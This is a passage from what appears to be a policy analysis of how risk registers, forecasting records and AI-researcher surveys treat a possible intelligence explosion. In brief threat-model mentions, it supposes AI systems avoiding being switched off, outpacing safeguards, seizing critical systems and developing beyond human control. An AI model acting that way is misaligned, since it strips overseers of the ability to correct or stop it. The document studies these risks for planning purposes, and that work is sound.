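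Before officials can rate a risk, they have to write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the UK Government defines as the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. The likelihood score applies to that scenario. For a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, the scenario has up to half the population falling ill, and officials rate its likelihood at 5–25 per cent and its impact as catastrophic.

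Hydrologists can use river records to help decide which extreme floods to exclude from a scenario. For an intelligence explosion, the rule for excluding extremes becomes circular, because officials need some idea of its probability before they can decide whether to include it. Those who think it highly unlikely will leave it out and write about something else, perhaps a cyber attack that uses AI. The resulting entry may be useful and well supported, but officials will have excluded the intelligence explosion without scoring it.

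How the worst-case rule applies to AI then depends on what "highly unlikely" means. An earlier UK Government paper on frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems, found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat. It added that many experts considered one highly unlikely, because AI systems would have to outpace safeguards, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off. Officials who applied the rule literally would exclude the threat. Yet for terrorism and cyber attacks, the UK Government's *Risk assessment methodology* uses an intelligence yardstick on which "highly unlikely" means roughly 10 to 20 per cent. A risk with that probability would fall in the second-highest band of the matrix. The experts may have meant a far lower probability, but the phrase alone doesn't show whether they did.

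Suppose officials do include an intelligence explosion and ask ten experts for its probability over five years. Five answer 20 per cent and five answer 0.2 per cent. The ordinary average is 10.1 per cent, which puts the explosion in the same likelihood band as the pandemic. The geometric mean, found by multiplying the ten answers and taking the tenth root, is 2 per cent, one band lower. The score therefore depends on the choice of average, and neither average matches any expert's estimate. *Building resilience*, the Royal Academy of Engineering's review of the British method, stresses actively exploring uncertainty and being transparent about assumptions. Officials could do that here by publishing the spread of answers beside the score.

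The wide bands hide other differences. If Marta's 15 per cent and Jonas's 1.5 per cent applied to the register's five-year period, they would fall in neighbouring bands despite being ten times apart. A supereruption somewhere in the world has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of happening within five years, roughly 670 times the chance of a 3-kilometre asteroid impact, but both would go in the lowest band. The impact scale also stops at 5, the score already given to a national power outage, so human extinction could not score higher.

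Officials can still score some risks without relying on how often they have happened before. For malicious attacks, the UK Government weighs the attackers' intent and capability against the vulnerability of their targets. A similar method could help assess the first link in an intelligence explosion, the automation of AI research, because companies' plans are evidence of intent and tests of their systems are evidence of capability. It would help much less with the second link, because neither intent nor capability shows that the feedback loop would sustain itself.

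### Why the registers leave it out

The UK Government said in the 2023 edition of the register that it left out chronic risks to make the document more usable for emergency planners, and because these risks needed a separate process. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* says that traditional probabilistic assessment is less effective for these risks because they are systemic and enduring. It therefore uses existing scenarios and futures workshops, and says it does not try to predict the future.

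These are good reasons to treat antimicrobial resistance or an ageing population separately from floods, but they apply to an intelligence explosion only if takeoff is slow. A takeoff that lasted only months would be closer to the register's definition of an acute risk. Older guidance, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, had the same limitation. It told officials to describe the worst case for a chronic risk as an increase or decrease over a set period. That works for a steady trend, but a scenario that extended past growth would miss an explosion because the trend would change.

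The workshop advice in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* could also discourage groups from considering extreme scenarios. It encourages an early discussion in which participants reject nothing as too improbable, but it also warns against "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives", on the grounds that the future will probably mix good and bad, as the present does. That assumption is reasonable for most of the 26 risks, but it could lead a group discussing an intelligence explosion to discard the outcomes that make the subject important.

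Another reason concerns what emergency planners can do. Jarvis wrote that the UK Government reviews the register to keep the scenarios most suitable for emergency preparation. The government also plans for consequences that many risks share, such as disruption to essential services. Stockpiles and response teams would help after an AI-assisted attack on the electricity grid, but they would be of little use if people had lost control of the institutions that deploy them. Willis and colleagues assessed six risks and marked response and recovery as not applicable only for AI, citing uncertainty about how a disaster would unfold. They did list preventive measures, including pausing development until safety protocols exist and being able to withdraw or reverse a system that causes harm.

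Assessors have also limited how far ahead they look. The UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* stopped at 2025 because AI was changing quickly and there were no agreed measures of its progress. This avoided poorly supported forecasts but left the most uncertain years unexamined. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has a longer horizon and includes one scenario in which AI progress "takes off", although it is not a statement of policy.

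The government also withholds some highly sensitive risks from the public register, so its classified assessment may contain AI scenarios that the published version lacks. The public documents can also fall behind events. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a date of 2027 for the automation of AI research, which is within the two-year period for which the World Economic Forum's respondents had ranked AI 30th. The UK Government plans to publish its next *Chronic Risks Analysis* before the end of the current Parliament, which could last until 2029.

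## How accurate long-range forecasts have been

Few researchers have checked the accuracy of forecasts made ten or more years ahead. The success rates they report range from 3 per cent to almost 90 per cent, and much of that gap comes from how they chose and scored the forecasts.

### Nuclear weapons and borders

*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few tests of long-range forecasting to use probabilities. It scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. The forecasters estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries would become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether particular borders would change or regions break away.

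Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

| Forecasts 25 years ahead | Nuclear status | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.08 | 0.15 |
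| Rule: always give the true frequency of change | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Rule: always predict no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The forecasters beat both simple rules, even though the first relied on a frequency that nobody could have known in 1997. Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72 per cent to countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9 per cent to those that did not. They also raised fewer false alarms than the other forecasters, but specialists had no advantage on questions about borders.

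Tetlock and colleagues admit that their study favoured the forecasters by asking easy questions about slow changes in a calm period. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and 65 per cent of their answers were zero. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up on the same data, also attributes the high scores to easy questions and unusually able professionals. The original study disproves the claim that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead, but it is much less useful for judging forecasts of a fast change that has never happened.

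### Military and other technology

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s, most of them about 2020. Their sources included official studies, a magazine article and a novel. One forecast was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 to 1, with partial credit. A technology counted as achieved if a complete system anywhere in the world had passed its tests, was on sale or was in at least experimental use.

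The average mark was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, communications and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti compared this with earlier studies by Albright (2002), Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011), and Fye and colleagues (2013).

| Study | Forecasts | Test of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology, 20–30 years ahead | Technology available by the date | Average mark of 0.76 |
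| Albright | Made in 1967 about the year 2000 | Judged correct | About 80% for computers and communications, under about 50% for other fields |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 on mental health care, 30 years ahead | Scenario did or did not occur, as predicted | 13 of 18 (72%) |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts 11 or more years ahead | Event close to the predicted year | 14% |

Fye and colleagues got a much lower figure partly because they scored timing. They allowed an error of 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date, so a forecast made in 2000 that a technology would arrive in 2020 would pass only if it arrived between 2014 and 2026. If the technology arrived in 2010, the forecast would fail their test but pass Kott and Perconti's. For a government preparing for an intelligence explosion, a ten-year error could matter as much as a false alarm.

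Kott and Perconti also graded the forecasts without their qualifications. If a source wrote that a weapon might be possible provided research went well, they graded the claim that the weapon would exist. Their result therefore does not measure calibration. They also did not count important technologies that the forecasters had failed to predict, which they call perhaps the most serious limitation of their study.

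Albright attributes the good record of forecasts about computers to the steady trends that computer costs and capabilities were already following in 1967. Similar trends may help forecasters estimate how much computing power AI developers will have in ten years. But an intelligence explosion would require a change in the trend, and these studies don't show that forecasters can predict such changes.

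### Writers, futurists and the people who mark them

Lists of successful predictions often feature people who became famous because they were right. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to avoid this bias by choosing Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their fiction. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems Fine* describes how the company Arb Research looked for predictions in 475 files covering about a third of the three writers' non-fiction. Contractors then graded hundreds of the predictions. Among those for at least thirty years ahead, Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35 per cent.

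Whether "half right" is impressive depends on how hard the predictions were. In 1964 Asimov wrote that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books, which sounds obvious now but did not then. Arb rated difficulty on a five-point scale, from things that were already generally known to predictions with no trend to go on. But the raters already knew how things had turned out, and hindsight can make a bold success look easy or a vague one look precise. Contradictory predictions can also make the count misleading. Heinlein predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and in another that they would have conquered it, so one of the two had to be right.

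Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict in *futurist predictions*. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that many of their predictions were too vague or too distant to score. Among the predictions he could score, Patrick Dixon's were right 10 per cent of the time, Ray Kurzweil's 7 per cent and Michio Kaku's 3 per cent. An article had credited Kurzweil with 86 per cent, but Luu got 7 per cent when he scored the list of predictions that the article cited.

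Others have rated Kurzweil's predictions more generously than Luu did. For *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, Armstrong (2020) asked volunteers to rate predictions that Kurzweil published in 1999. They rated more than half of those for 2019 as strongly wrong, whereas an earlier exercise had found his predictions for 2009 about evenly divided between right and wrong. Karnofsky called this record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu objects that Karnofsky counted "weakly true" predictions as successes, although a prediction that is only weakly true is false as written. A reply, *dan luu on futurist predictions*, disagrees with how Luu evaluates track records. The dispute is partly about what predictions are for, since a near miss may be acceptable to a reader who wants to know the general direction of technology but not to someone choosing a date for a policy.

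Vague wording makes such disputes hard to settle. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gives the example of a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Read literally, the forecast was wrong, but it was very good for an estimate made twenty years ahead. The forecast did not specify how large an error to allow. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, by Luke Muehlhauser, reports that the organisation commissioned a new study of long-range forecasts and also found its results hard to learn from, partly for this reason. Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check if nobody still collects the relevant figures when it comes due.

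Forecasters can also improve their records by choosing which predictions to make or mention. Someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 20 right can mention only the 20. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his bets, but Luu notes that Caplan mostly bets against other people's rash claims. Someone using this method would never predict a major change until it was already very likely.

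Luu's review is more useful for understanding why forecasts fail. Kurzweil extended curves of computer performance without examining what produced them, at a time when engineers expected the gains from smaller transistors to weaken. Luu found better forecasts among people with detailed knowledge, such as Microsoft executives writing about the Internet in the 1990s. He chose these people from memory, so his sample may make such forecasters look more accurate than they are. The pattern he found also fits poorly with the border forecasts in Tetlock's study, where specialists did no better than others. Still, it gives a reason to prefer a forecast that explains how AI research speeds up over one that only extends a curve.

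### What people have predicted about AI

Many AI milestones have not arrived by the dates forecast for them. In 1958 the researchers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years.

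In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published the best-known collection of predictions about when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of the 95 dated predictions put it 15 to 25 years away, whatever decade they were made in, and experts' dates were much like other people's. Many readers took this as support for the joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away.

The 95 predictions, spread over about six decades, are limited evidence for that conclusion. Nearly two-thirds of them fell outside the 15-to-25-year range. People who expect AI soon are more likely to publish a date than people who expect it in two centuries or never, so a collection of published dates tends to leave out the sceptics. The predictions were also not independent. Muehlhauser reviewed a later version of the collection in 2016 and found that about 70 per cent came from three groups: the first AI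 scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

Even if forecasts really do cluster around twenty years ahead, that would not prove that the forecasters were careless. Suppose that human-level AI has a 3.4 per cent chance of arriving in any given year. Every year until it arrives, a forecaster who knows this will correctly say that it has an even chance of arriving within twenty years. The cluster would be more worrying if forecasters had claimed to see signs of progress that should have brought the date closer.

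More recently, forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems reached it in July of that year. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks of AI ability often can no longer be used to distinguish the best systems within two years of release, because those systems score too close to the maximum. They also report that, as of 2025, forecasts on the website Metaculus for defined levels of AGI had moved from about 50 years away to about five. Lifland's dates for automation also moved several years earlier between December 2025 and November 2026.

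The Olympiad result is stronger evidence than Lifland's revision, because a forecast had given a low probability to something that then happened. Lifland only changed his mind, and his new date could prove too early. The early optimists and the recent pessimists were also mostly predicting different things. Simon predicted a machine that could do all human work, while a benchmark covers a narrow set of tasks that developers can target directly. Someone could therefore underestimate test scores and still be too optimistic about when AI will run a research laboratory. The recent errors weaken the assumption that AI forecasts are always too early, but they don't show that an intelligence explosion is near.

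### "Such predictions have always failed"

Someone taking the outside view judges a forecast by the record of similar forecasts, without examining its particular argument. They would argue that today's predictions of an intelligence explosion deserve little belief, because people have repeatedly predicted machines that would transform the world and every prediction that has come due has failed. Karnofsky describes a broader version, in which people should doubt that they can say anything useful about the distant future, even when they cannot find the flaw in a particular argument.

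The evidence supports treating long-range forecasts with caution, but not ignoring them altogether. Tetlock's specialists beat simple rules when forecasting 25 years ahead, and the writers Arb scored were right about a third to a half of the time, apparently with little effort. Futurists did far worse by Luu's scoring.

Every prediction that human-level AI would arrive by now has failed, as must be the case for any event that has not yet happened. Every prediction that people would fly powered aeroplanes before 1903 also failed, and those failures did not show whether powered flight was impossible or would only come later. Failed predictions can still be evidence that the forecasters lack insight. Suppose a reader thinks a group is equally likely to have real insight, in which case half its dates are right, or to have none, in which case 5 per cent are. After four independent failures, the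 probability that the group has insight falls from 50 per cent to about 7. If all four dates rested on the same mistaken assumption, they amount to little more than one failure, and the probability falls only to about 34 per cent. The overlap that Muehlhauser found among the AI predictions therefore makes their failures weaker evidence against the forecasters than a simple count suggests.

Karnofsky replies that modern AI forecasters put in more work than Asimov did for his casual remarks, because they compare arguments and state their uncertainty. He adds that even a method that is right only half the time on hard questions would justify taking the possibility seriously. Luu answers that adding probabilities to a weak analysis does not make it good, and he thinks that some recent work on the long-term future repeats the futurists' errors. Karnofsky has a stake in the answer, since he has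 argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and Open Philanthropy helped pay for the analysis of Tetlock's data.

His reply is a good answer to outright dismissal, but it doesn't show that the extra work has made AI forecasts more accurate, because few of the dates in modern long-range forecasts have passed. The failures of the 1960s are a good reason to distrust a confident date, especially one based on a single trend. They are a much weaker reason to reject a modest probability, and no reason to ignore new measurements that Simon could not have made.

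### An event without a precedent

Tetlock and colleagues also asked their 1997 group about an event with no post-war precedent, the use of a nuclear weapon in combat. On average, the nuclear specialists put the chance of this happening within 25 years at 11 per cent, and the rest of the group put it at 18 per cent. It didn't happen, so the specialists scored better. If it had happened within the first ten years, they would have scored worse. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether the true risk was tiny or as high as 5 per cent a year. Even at 5 per cent a year, the world had about a 28 per cent chance of getting through the 25 years without a nuclear attack.

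The specialists were skilled at predicting which countries would build a nuclear bomb, but that skill did not show how likely anyone was to use one. Similarly, a forecaster with a good record on AI benchmarks deserves some trust on whether and when AI research will be automated, but much less on whether the resulting loop would sustain itself. Based on this record, a planner has reason to forecast automation from measured trends and allow a wide range of dates, but not to put the probability of a self-sustaining loop close to zero or close to certainty.

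Waiting for the outcome may not settle the matter either. Marta gave a fast explosion a 15 per cent chance and Jonas gave it 1.5 per cent. If none happens, a reader who had trusted them equally should favour Jonas only slightly, with 54 per cent of their trust in him and 46 per cent in Marta, because both had thought an explosion unlikely. An earlier result would be more informative. If AI took over all AI research and the loop then faded, which Marta thought 40 per cent likely and Jonas 88 per cent, the same reader should put about 69 per cent of their trust in Jonas and 31 per cent in Marta.

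## What surveys and interviews of AI researchers show

AI researchers do the work that an intelligence explosion would have to speed up, and since 2012 several groups have asked them what they expect. The most quoted answers are predicted dates for human-level AI. Questions about what would happen next are rarer but matter more here, because people who agree on the date can still give probabilities of an explosion that differ by a factor of ten.

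### How soon after human-level AI?

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of specialists in 2012 and 2013. They used the older definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and then to estimate the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years of that point and within 30 years.

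| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 72 of 111 | 65% | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 29% | 5% | 50% |
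| **All** | **170 of 549** | **31%** | **10%** | **75%** |

Every group thought a jump within two years unlikely, but the groups differed much more on the likelihood of one within thirty years. People from the AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 replies, which strongly influenced the overall median of 75 per cent for the thirty-year period. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) criticises the sample for this reason. It counts only the 29 most-cited authors as leading experts and suggests that people who work on AGI may be predisposed to expect it early.

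Human researchers with better computers might reach superintelligence over thirty years without an explosion, but reaching it within two years would be hard to explain unless AI had greatly accelerated the research. The 10 per cent figure is therefore the closer of the two to a probability of a fast explosion, given that HLMI arrives.

Müller and Bostrom worried that sceptics would refuse to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, told them that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. They then pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents by email, but only three responded. None of the three expected HLMI later than the average for their group. Three people are too few to show whether sceptics were under-represented, and Müller and Bostrom compared only the dates these people gave for HLMI, not their views on superintelligence. They also left answers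 of "never" out of their average dates, which removed 28 respondents from the figure for a 90 per cent chance of HLMI. Their stated aim was to "gauge the perception" among experts, not to obtain well-founded predictions.

### The question about an explosion

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the latest of four surveys that the research project AI Impacts has run since 2016 among people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the wording of a question about an intelligence explosion. Respondents read an argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that in less than five years this loop "could" make technology advance more than ten times as fast. They then say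 how likely they think the argument is to be "broadly correct".

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the answers from the first survey, in 2016.

| Answer | Probability | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely | 81–100% | 12% |
| Likely | 61–80% | 17% |
| About even | 41–60% | 21% |
| Unlikely | 21–40% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 0–20% | 26% |

The word "could" makes these answers hard to interpret, because a researcher may accept that the loop could have this effect and still expect that it would not. The argument is also about technology in general, so someone who expects AI to improve explosively inside laboratories, while slow factories and clinical trials hold back everything else, might reasonably answer "quite unlikely". The lowest band is so wide that Jonas, who gave the loop a 12 per cent chance of sustaining itself, would tick the same box as someone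 who thought that impossible.

In 2022 and 2023 the median answer was again "about even", and according to Grace and colleagues a majority chose that answer or a higher one. Opinion could have shifted without changing the median answer, because each answer covers a range of 20 percentage points. In 2016 the respondents had split equally between the top three answers and the bottom two, so a slightly more sceptical sample would have put the median in "unlikely". AI Impacts has answers about an intelligence explosion from only 299 of the 2,778 people who took part in 2023, because it gave most questions to only some respondents.

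Answers to two related questions were similarly stable. In all three surveys the median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that global technological progress would accelerate dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80 per cent chance within thirty. The median estimate of the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of HLMI was 10 per cent each time, the same as in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The thirty-year estimate was 50 per cent in 2016 and 60 per cent in the later two surveys. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect a rapid acceleration but took the possibility seriously.

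The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of HLMI by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. As a group, researchers came to expect human-level AI sooner but barely changed their view of what would follow. That was reasonable, because the new language models of those years could do more tasks but provided little evidence about whether a loop of AI systems doing AI research would sustain itself.

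AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the project sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The date for a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved earlier again, to 2042. Portfolio gives no result for the question about an intelligence explosion. The answers predate what researchers learned in 2025 and 2026, including METR's findings at Anthropic.

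One question from 2023 bears on whether the loop could sustain itself. Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much of each of five inputs. Respondents thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress the most, and halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least, although they considered all five inputs important. If they are right, AI systems that replaced human researchers would be adding to one of the less important inputs. But many respondents answered 0 or 100 per cent, so Grace and colleagues suspected that some had misunderstood the question.

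### How wording changes the answers

The 2023 survey also shows how much a forecast can depend on how the question is framed. AI Impacts asked 1,714 people when machines would be able to outperform human workers at every *task* (HLMI), and 774 people when machines could do so in every *occupation* (full automation of labour). An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they were 2047 and 2116, a gap of 69 years. In the fourth survey the gap was still 56 years.

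Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers about tasks and occupations differ, but they offer several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may have taken "automation" to mean that employers had adopted the machines, although the question asked only whether automation would be feasible. Those asked about occupations had also just considered when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, which may have made full automation seem harder.

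AI Impacts also asked this group to name a job that would be among the last to become automatable. The most common category, with 91 answers, was computing and mathematics, which includes AI research. People who expect an intelligence explosion usually assume that AI research will be automated while much other work still needs people. If AI research were instead among the last jobs to become automatable, AI systems could not improve themselves without humans until machines could already do almost everything else.

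The answer format also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents received three probabilities (10, 50 and 90 per cent) and estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to become that likely. The other half received three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimated the probability of HLMI by each. Respondents who estimated years put a 50 per cent chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who estimated probabilities put it 34 years away. AI Impacts does not know which format is more accurate and weights them equally, so the date of 2047 is a compromise. The shift since 2022 still looks real, because even 34 years is shorter than the 2022 survey's combined forecast of 37 years.

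AI Impacts produced the 2047 date by fitting a smooth curve to each researcher's three answers and then averaging the curves. Both steps involve judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* The result is the year by which the average probability of HLMI reaches 50 per cent, not the year by which half of the researchers expect it. Suppose five researchers give HLMI a 95, 90, 40, 15 and 10 per cent chance of arriving by a certain year. The average is 50 per cent, so that year would be the headline date, although three of the five think that HLMI will probably arrive later.

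Wording may have even larger effects on estimates of how likely rare events are. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risks from AI fell by a factor of nearly a million when the question included examples of other unlikely events and their odds. AI researchers are more used to numbers and might be less easily swayed. Even so, the safest use of a survey figure for an explosion is to compare it with earlier answers to the same question.

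### Interviews with 25 researchers

Interviews can reveal reasons that a multiple-choice question misses. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. They found seven by searching the literature for terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and eight through conference workshops on subjects such as self-improving models. They found the other ten through professional contacts or by asking earlier interviewees to suggest people with different views. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked for non-profit organisations.

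Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, participants said it would make other risks worse by speeding up AI in general. In 17, they feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. These figures do not measure how many participants expected an intelligence explosion, since people can worry a great deal about something they consider unlikely.

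Participants largely agreed about the early steps. Seventeen described a path on which AI becomes very good at coding, then takes over parts of research and finally runs whole projects. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively. But participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 interviews. They mentioned limits on computing power in 11 interviews and limits on data in five.

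Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from deciding what to research, and many expected the second to be harder to automate. One doctoral student explained that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable. Models tend to learn what is typical in their training data, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the exceptional ideas in advance. If this is right, AI could run far more experiments without choosing better ones, and progress might speed up once and then level off.

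Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement, whereas academics more often saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. Everyone from the companies said that colleagues regularly discussed recursive improvement and that these conversations were encouraged. Academics often had not thought much about it, and one said that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Exceptions included a professor who saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student and a company researcher who expected change to be gradual and easy to observe.

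The interviewers' definition may have hidden some disagreement. They described an intelligence explosion as a process in which each AI develops its successor faster than it was itself developed, producing "exponential growth". But growth with a constant doubling time is exponential, so participants who expected steady doublings and those who expected ever shorter ones could both have accepted the description.

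The counts also depend on how the interviewers classified the answers. Field developed the categories alone, and the AI model Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts. According to the study's summary, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced research systems for internal use. In the deployment chart, only half of the 20 participants with a clear position expected companies to keep such systems internal, because several others gave more qualified answers. Field and colleagues do not claim a consensus among AI researchers. Because the group was small and deliberately chosen, the participants' reasons are more useful than the percentages.

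### Selection and incentives

Company staff differ even more from the general public than from academics. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues), which Anthropic published in October 2026, found that 91 per cent of the company's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of American adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5 per cent of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then.

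Company staff may know something that others do not, because they see unreleased systems and the results of internal experiments. One person interviewed by Field and colleagues said that researchers inside the companies had watched earlier arguments against rapid progress turn out to be false. Company staff may also get more out of the technology. In the Anthropic study, 59 per cent of staff said that AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26 per cent of American adults who used AI at work.

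But some interviewees pointed out that people who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies. Others said that AI companies had a reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors. Anonymity gave the interviewees less reason to advertise their employers, but it could not remove the influence of years spent working with people who shared the same expectations. Academics face pressure in the other direction. Some described a fear of losing funding and a culture that rewards criticism. Neither group's incentives show that its forecast is wrong.

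This split affects how to read the larger surveys. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its fourth survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less in the conferences and journals it samples. If the pattern in the interviews holds more widely, the survey would suggest that the field as a whole expects AI research to be automated later than it actually does. The survey would also leave out many of the people with the best access to evidence and the strongest financial interest in the answer.

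Poll results can depend heavily on who is asked. Müller and Bostrom report that at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, 41 per cent of 123 respondents said that machines would never be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Six years later, only 7 of their own 170 respondents (4 per cent) said that HLMI would never reach a 50 per cent probability. Simulating every aspect of intelligence is a harder test than doing most jobs, which explains some of the difference, but the two polls also drew on very different groups.

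Low response rates add to the uncertainty. In 2023, 15 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, which Grace and colleagues consider normal for a large survey of experts. If half of the respondents gave the explosion argument at least an even chance, but only 30 per cent of non-respondents would have done so, the true share among everyone invited would be 33 per cent. A larger sample would not correct this error if the same kinds of people continued to ignore the invitation.

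### Knowing AI and predicting it

Expertise in building AI is relevant to forecasting it, but forecasting is a separate skill. AI researchers can judge which parts of their work current systems do badly. Whether the feedback loop would sustain itself also depends on chip supply, investment and how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and a specialist in training language models may know little about these. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents have no known special skill at forecasting, and they treat the large effects of question wording as a sign that the forecasts may be inaccurate.

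Experts can be too cautious even about fairly narrow questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey in which the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14 per cent on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on one version of the test.

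Researchers disagree about whether recursive self-improvement already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a poll of 103 researchers by the news outlet Cybernews in October 2026. The poll defined recursive self-improvement as a system helping to create a better version of itself, which could then continue the process with little human involvement. About 26 per cent said it already existed, 21 per cent expected it within two years, 35 per cent expected it in three to 25 years, and 3 per cent said it would never happen. The sample is small, but the range of answers suggests that people would interpret the same new evidence differently.

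A survey is good evidence of how researchers' opinions are distributed. The 2016 answers disprove both the claim that only a fringe of AI researchers takes an intelligence explosion seriously and the claim that the field expects one. The wide range of answers also suggests that no argument or measurement known to most researchers had settled the question.

We cannot infer the probability of an explosion from the spread of answers. The 2016 answers average 43 per cent if each is placed at the middle of its band, but 38 per cent of respondents chose the highest or lowest band, so the average mostly reflects how many people of each opinion happened to answer. Like the earlier predictions of human-level AI, which came from a few overlapping groups, the answers are also not independent. Participants in Field and colleagues' study generally said their coworkers thought as they did, so asking ten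 researchers from one company may add little to asking one.

One possible reason company researchers expect faster progress is that they are better informed, but more surveys of the same kind would not show whether this is true. If it is, their forecasts for the next year or two should also be more accurate, which repeated panels with scored forecasts can check.

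## What forecasting tournaments, panels and markets show

Survey respondents usually lose nothing if they are wrong. Tournaments, repeated panels and markets keep each person's forecasts and compare them with events, which gives forecasters a reason to answer carefully. This works well when a scorer can check the outcome within a few years. A forecast of an intelligence explosion may go unchecked for decades, so organisers have had to find other ways to encourage careful answers.

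### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants, split almost evenly between experts and superforecasters, estimated the risks to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and other causes. They first answered alone, then discussed the questions in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and later in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's written reasons. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers also rewarded explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

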